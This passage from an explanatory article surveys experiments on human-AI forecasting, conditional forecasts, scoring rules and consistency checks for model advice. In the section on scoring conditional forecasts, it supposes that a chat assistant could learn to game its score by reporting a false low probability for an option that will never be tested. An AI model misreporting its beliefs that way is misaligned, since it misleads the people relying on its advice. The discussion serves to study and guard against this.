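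Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases where GPT-4o was right from those where it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction could tell the two apart fairly well, following it more often when it was right. When people also saw explanations, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result would explain how people could rely more on a fairly accurate model without becoming more accurate themselves.

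For example, suppose GPT-4o is right in 14 cases out of 20. Someone who sees only the predictions follows 12 of the 14 right ones and 3 of the 6 wrong ones. They get 15 cases right, counting the 3 wrong predictions they rejected. If reading the explanations leads them to follow one more right prediction and one more wrong one, they still get 15 right but agree with GPT-4o 17 times instead of 15.

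An explanation can therefore improve a person's decisions without increasing their overall trust in the model, if it shifts their trust from the wrong predictions to the right ones. The persuasive and propaganda styles may have made that shift harder. The share of people who were more accurate than GPT-4o itself was about 30% among those who saw only predictions, 31% with neutral explanations, 23% with persuasive ones and 24% with propaganda, but these differences could be due to chance.

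### Trials in which a model helped

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known favourable result. For this 2023 study, 991 people answered six questions about quantities at the end of that year, including the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December and the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act as a superforecaster, starting from base rates, giving the evidence on both sides and finishing with an estimate, often with a range. A second group had the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had a much weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

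The good adviser reduced people's average error by 24% compared with the control group. The biased one reduced it by 28%, even though its own forecasts were worse on all six questions. When asked directly, it forecast almost six times the true number of migrants and refugees crossing the Mediterranean that December.

Much of the surprise comes from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people seem to have answered with something like Bitcoin's price, which is many orders of magnitude too small, and the biased adviser's huge numbers happened to bring its users closer to the correct answer. Without that question, the good adviser reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the question only after seeing the data, but they give a sensible reason.

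Even the biased adviser helped, perhaps because most people have little idea how many flights operate in a day. Its estimate was 46% too high, but it gave users the right order of magnitude. They did worse than the control group on the exchange rate, where the current rate is already a useful guide. So a model may help people a lot when they lack basic facts, even if it isn't good at forecasting.

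A shared adviser can also improve individual forecasts while making the group's median forecast worse. With the Bitcoin question again left out, the median forecasts of people with the biased adviser had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the good adviser. Taking the median doesn't cancel a mistake that everyone gets from the same model. The study can't show how any group would have compared with people who had no chatbot.

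A newer trial did include people without a model. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, used yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The 77 people in the main analysis worked in teams of three, but each gave their own probabilities. Some teams had one of four models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people with models by how they had used them:

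| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model almost matched the market, while the nine who used it to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Ming suggests that the second group used the model to confirm their reasoning instead of challenging it. But people chose their own styles, and the first group also scored much higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so telling someone else to work that way might not have the same effect.

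People who mostly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, worse than even the weakest model's 0.071. This is hard to explain, because they should have scored about as well as the models. They may have asked poor questions or changed the answers more than Ming's label implies.

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without one and much worse than the models' own 0.055. Most people with a model would have done better to submit its forecast unchanged. Schoenegger and colleagues had foreseen this possibility. They compared forecasting to chess, where adding a human partner to the best computers improved play for about a decade and then stopped helping. Vivalt writes that AI already does better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events, so the useful comparison may increasingly be between a person with a model and the model alone.

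More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results, either. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery where AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell.

### What differed between the experiments

These experiments seem to disagree partly because they made different comparisons:

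| Experiment | Model | What people got from it | Compared with | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | ChatGPT without live data | A conversation about one share | Their own first forecasts, and discussion with colleagues | Worse |
| Kanis and colleagues | GPT-4o | Pros and cons | No model | No clear change |
| Marusich and colleagues | GPT-4o | A two-way prediction with reasons | The same prediction without reasons | No clear change |
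| Schoenegger and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Numerical forecasts and reasons | A weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts | Better |
| Ming | Four models, including Gemini 3 Pro | Open-ended help with probabilities | No model | Slightly better on average |

Marusich and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the explanation, because everyone in their experiment saw a prediction. Adding reasons brought no clear benefit. Kanis and colleagues supplied reasons without a forecast and also found no clear benefit in their main test. The largest improvement came in Schoenegger's trial, where people could get a numerical forecast. But that trial also gave them a stronger model and more advice than the control group had, so we can't attribute the improvement to the number alone.

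Ming's pilot is weak evidence that the number matters. Another 30 people used a small model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Those who would otherwise have copied a model's answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no model. Users rated their satisfaction at about 1 or 2 out of 10, though some still reasoned well with the model.

It may also matter whether a prediction shows the model's uncertainty. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o's "pass" or "fail" looked the same whether the case was obvious or close to a toss-up. In an earlier study from 2024, members of the same team found that people made better decisions when they also saw how uncertain a prediction was. A reader who sees a 55% chance of passing has reason to look again at the student's record, while a fluent paragraph on why the student will pass may discourage that. A direct test would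 give people the same model's probability alone, its reasons alone, or both, on enough separate questions that no single outcome could decide the result.

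## Testing a model before relying on its strategic advice

Models have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, but few of its questions resemble the ones executives ask. Unlike a tournament question, "Should we enter the Scottish market?" has no deadline, no source that settles it and no outcome that everyone will see. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists questions that matter to its author, such as how much new housing policies will lower rents, and notes that many are long-range, conditional or hard to resolve.

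Strategic advice is usually conditional, because it compares what would follow from different actions. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, give the example of a company choosing between marketing campaigns. The company has to predict sales under each campaign, but it will see results only for the one it runs. Those results may take years, and they depend partly on how rivals respond.

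### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A forecast of what will happen "if the firm enters" can mean two different things. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and healthier. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin does little. The blogger Dynomight uses this example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* to criticise the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to base decisions on conditional prediction markets. The same confusion can affect business advice. Companies that enter new markets often have cash to spare, so a model may treat entry as a sign of strength and predict success for a firm that is weak. (Hanson replied that bets and decisions should use the same kind of conditional, without saying which kind.)

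A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a hypothetical government that imposes social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a Covid outbreak above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and nothing else does, every forecast is wrong. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can both be right, but only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the government's decision. A firm's published forecast may not meet that condition, because it may also influence the firm's rivals.

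Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that the usual scores no longer reward honesty, because only one decision will be made and so only one forecast can be checked against an outcome. Suppose an adviser knows that entering Scotland alone has a 60% chance of success and entering with a certain partner has a 5% chance. The firm will take whichever option the adviser rates higher. If the adviser honestly gives 60% and 5%, the firm enters alone, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the adviser instead gives 1% and 5%, the firm enters with the partner and almost certainly fails, and the false 1% is never tested. The adviser's expected score is then about 0.05, which is much better because lower Brier scores are better.

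One remedy is to choose at random occasionally. Suppose the firm follows the higher forecast nine times in ten, takes the other option one time in ten, and divides each score by the probability of choosing that option. On average, the adviser's total then equals the sum of the scores for both options: 0.29 for the honest adviser and 0.64 for the dishonest one. Few boards would decide at random whether to enter a country, but a firm could use this method for small, repeated choices, such as which towns get an advertisement. Boeken and colleagues show that in some settings a firm can instead reward the adviser for good results and add a smaller reward for accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with advisers who have their own stake in the decision.

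Developers could unintentionally reward the same trick in a chat assistant if they trained it only on the results of advice that people followed, even though nobody pays a chat assistant for its score.

### Simulations that run both choices

In a simulation, researchers can go back and try the other option. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used the strategy game FreeCiv, with five computer-controlled civilisations competing. They paused eight games at turn 60, described each in a written report, and continued each game from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. They then compared the true probability of each later event, obtained from these runs, with forecasts from 24 models.

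After the models made their first forecasts, the researchers told them one true fact about what happened later and asked them to forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the changes were often too large or too small, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. None of the models beat a base rate taken from the other games, even though that base rate did not use the new fact.

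Models did better when they forecast the effect of a vaccine in a simulated epidemic. All 23 models in that comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 beat the textbook epidemic equations. The researchers ran each model at its lowest reasoning setting, so these results may understate what the models can do.

An earlier pilot, also called *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), included a control that firms could copy. Adding an irrelevant "if" clause to the question hardly changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, but adding a real condition, that a civilisation became a republic, made its forecasts much less accurate. The conditional wording alone therefore did not cause the drop in accuracy.

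*CivWorldBench* (2026) offers some evidence that performance in games can indicate real forecasting ability. The scores of eleven models in its simulated worlds correlated with their places on real-world forecasting leaderboards. Games are still an imperfect guide to business, because computer players follow a program, while a rival company may do something new. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, early in a strategic game, models revised their beliefs roughly as probability theory requires, but did so less well as the game went on. The same may happen when a firm returns to one long conversation with a model after each of a rival's moves.

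Giving a model records of past decisions may improve its forecasts. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), models predicted how much untested changes would improve AI systems. Adding records of earlier experiments from the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains by 0.27 on average, and the models then beat two standard statistical methods in all five settings. However, software experiments are quick and plentiful, and most firms have far fewer past market entries to give a model.

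### From a memo to scoreable forecasts

Suppose a Dublin firm that sells payroll software to restaurants asks a model whether to expand into Scotland. The model writes this memo (the firm, the memo and all the figures below are invented):

> Scotland is an attractive next market. Restaurant owners there are frustrated with the leading supplier, whose product looks dated. A spring launch at a price 20% below that supplier's should win customers quickly and keep them. The supplier is unlikely to respond in the short run. With disciplined spending, the Scottish office should cover its costs within about eighteen months.

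Almost any result would fit this memo. If the launch failed, the firm could conclude that its spending wasn't disciplined or that the short run had ended. To make the advice testable, someone at the firm has to pick out the claims that matter to the decision and give each one a number, a date and a source for checking the result. They would leave out "attractive", because no event could prove it wrong. The firm then asks the model for probabilities and saves them before it decides.

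The forecasts also need baselines for comparison. One uses base rates from ten earlier launches by this firm and similar ones. A second, cruder baseline gives an 80% chance to whatever happened in the firm's last launch, in Wales. The first five forecasts apply only if the firm opens a Scottish office by 1 March 2027, and the sixth only if it doesn't.

| Forecast | Model | Base rate | Same as last time |
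|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least 40 Scottish restaurants are paying customers on 31 August 2027 | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 2. The leading supplier cuts its list price by 10% or more by 31 August 2027 | 15% | 40% | 80% |
| 3. At least 80% of customers who join by 31 May 2027 are still paying on 30 November 2027 | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| 4. The Scottish office stays within its £300,000 budget for the first year | 80% | 30% | 20% |
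| 5. Scottish sales exceed Scottish costs in August 2028 | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 6. The firm signs at least 60 new Irish customers by 31 August 2027 | 50% | 70% | 80% |

(For the sixth forecast, the base rate comes from ten earlier six-month periods without a launch, and "last time" means the most recent of them.)

Suppose the firm enters. The sixth forecast lapses, although it was part of the case for entering. Forecasts 1, 2 and 3 come true, but the office overspends and is still losing money in August 2028. The average Brier scores are 0.375 for the model, 0.212 for the base rates and 0.160 for the crude rule.

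One decision by one rival determined which method scored best, so this result is weak evidence that the model is a poor adviser. If the supplier had kept its price and the office had covered its costs as a result, the scores would have been 0.195, 0.252 and 0.400, reversing the order. The forecasts also stop in 2028, but the firm may care more about its position in 2032, and good forecasts to 2028 don't guarantee good ones to 2032.

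### How many forecasts make a track record

To compare two forecasters fairly, we give them the same questions and take the difference between their Brier scores on each one. This difference varies a lot by luck. If one forecaster gives 70% and the other 50%, the first scores better by 0.16 when the event happens and worse by 0.24 when it doesn't. For events that are close to toss-ups, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.2, a reasonable figure for two forecasters who typically disagree by about 20 percentage points.

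If *s* is this standard deviation and *d* is the true average difference, the number of questions needed is

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*d*)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *s* = 0.2, detecting a difference of *d* = 0.02 takes about *n* = 785 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 126, and 0.10 takes 32. For comparison, superforecasters beat the public by 0.025 in ForecastBench's 2024 exercise.

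These figures assume that the questions are independent, but the five about Scotland clearly are not. If the differences on five questions about the same launch have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the firm needs 2.2 times as many questions, or about 1,730 from about 345 launches.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of revising GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. The revisions improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138, which is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). But averaging ten of GPT-5.1's forecasts gave 0.142, and even with 1,587 questions, the difference between that and 0.138 was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). With a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a gap that small would take about 18,000 questions.

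Twenty resolved forecasts are therefore too few for a firm to tell which of two good models is better, or whether a model's better-argued forecasts are more accurate. If the true difference is 0.02, the firm has only about a 7% chance of getting a statistically significant result. The difference would have to be about 0.13 for the firm to detect it reliably with twenty independent questions.

Even twenty forecasts can reveal serious overconfidence. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 90% probability to each of twenty independent claims, fourteen or fewer will come true only about 1% of the time. The forecasts may also reveal a repeated mistake, such as underestimating costs every time, which the firm can look for in the next memo. The firm will also learn which of its questions nobody could settle.

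A firm with too few questions of its own to test a model can use public ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tests models on a sample of 3,000 from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket questions and compares their scores with base rates. A firm could do the same with questions that resolved after a model's training cutoff and are similar to the firm's own, such as whether a company will cut a price or close a plant. This would show how well the model forecasts that kind of event, but not how well it predicts the effects of the firm's own decisions.

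### Checks that need no outcome

Some checks give results at once, and the easiest is to ask for the best account of the opposite outcome. Doing this reduces hindsight bias in people. With a model, the firm can open two new conversations, ask in one why the Scottish launch will succeed and in the other why it will fail, and ask each for the probability of success. If the answers are 75% and 35%, the original figure depended heavily on how somebody phrased the request. If both accounts are equally convincing, the quality of the original account was no reason to believe it. However, there seems to be no direct evidence that models whose answers change less are more accurate.

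A second check is whether the model's related probabilities are consistent. Suppose it gives a 15% chance that the supplier will cut its price, and a 40% chance that the office will cover its costs if the price is cut. The chance of both must be 0.15 × 0.40, or 6%. If the model gives 20% when asked separately for that chance, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tried ten checks of this kind on forecasters built from eight models. They measured inconsistency by how much a clever gambler could win for certain by betting against the forecasts. The table shows how closely inconsistency went with a worse Brier score across forecasters, for questions from forecasting websites and for questions that a model wrote from news articles:

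| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same for a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The checks on conditional forecasts were the most informative, which is useful to anyone who wants strategic advice. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. But the ten checks together correlated with accuracy slightly more strongly than scores on a general knowledge test did (0.55 versus 0.38). Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that won't resolve until 2028, since consistency may be all anyone can test before then.

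Passing the simpler checks is weak evidence that a model forecasts well. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the first two perfectly, and Yang and colleagues found that most models gave highly consistent forecasts for the possible outcomes of a single event. Making forecasts more consistent also doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to be more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve. Yuan and Alur's team later removed every inconsistency from GPT-5.1's forecasts with the smallest possible changes, and the Brier score improved by only 2.8%.

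The third check is whether a model's forecasts change in a predictable direction as it reasons. If a forecaster can tell in advance that more thought will raise a 70% forecast, the forecast should already be higher. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to measure how strongly a model's starting belief predicts the next change in that belief across many questions. A score of zero means the starting belief doesn't predict the change. With a score of 0.05, a belief that starts at 80% moves up by an average of three percentage points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 20%, so the model tends to become more confident in its first opinion.

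Scores were positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which models reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores, so this check tracks accuracy to some extent. But the six models are old, and the researchers inferred their beliefs by having another model read their reasoning.

The closest evidence on arguing the opposite case also comes from He and colleagues. On forecasting questions, telling models to think critically lowered the score for three of the six models and raised it for the other three. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of these questions, the score did not differ significantly from zero in any of the 18 set-ups. Debate may therefore stop a model from reinforcing its first opinion, but this result doesn't show that its final forecast is more accurate.

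Firms can also test how a model responds to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired forecasting questions with 1,613 news items and compared how models and the Metaculus crowd changed their forecasts. The models usually changed theirs too little. Even the best matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) only 35% of the time, though one reached 49% when asked only which way the forecast should move. The larger models did worse when they were also given all the earlier news. All the models were very small, and the study compared them with the crowd rather than with actual outcomes, so it doesn't show that larger changes would have been more accurate.

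The Dublin firm could run a small version of this test by telling the model in one conversation that the supplier has halved its price, and in another that the supplier has redesigned its logo. The price cut should lower the sales forecast considerably, and the new logo should hardly change it. A model that reacts equally to both isn't using the news sensibly. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the models in FreeCiv usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

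### What the reasons are still good for

Written reasons are still useful. Karvetski and colleagues found that very poor ones are a warning sign, and reasons also have uses unrelated to judging accuracy.

When a forecast comes with reasons, people can correct the facts behind it, which they couldn't do with only "70%". In the memo, the case for Scotland depends partly on the leading supplier's product being dated. A salesperson who knows that the supplier released a new version last month can point this out, and the firm can ask for a corrected forecast. Reasons also help people see what the model left out. A restaurant owner would immediately notice that the memo doesn't mention how the firm will support customers who call on a Saturday night. And if the firm knows that the forecast assumes a stable price, it knows to ask again when the price changes.

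Reasons can also help when forecasts conflict. Yuan, Alur and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but if 40% was right, it makes that forecast worse. The numbers alone don't show which forecast to change, but the reasons might, for example if the forecaster considered recent polls for only one of them.

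Researchers trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading the reasons given for a group of related questions. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when they trained it without the reasons, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The improvement was just as large (9.7%) when the training didn't reward consistency, so the gain in accuracy did not come from consistency.

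This is good evidence that written reasons can contain information that the probabilities lack. It doesn't show that persuasive reasons are better, since the reasons included facts from web searches, and the small model had learned from real outcomes how to use them. An executive reading the same text has had no such training. In Lukassen and colleagues' experiment, explanations made simulated readers less likely to spot misleading forecasts. So, as a precaution, people can write down their own probability first, and then read the model's reasons for facts they can check.
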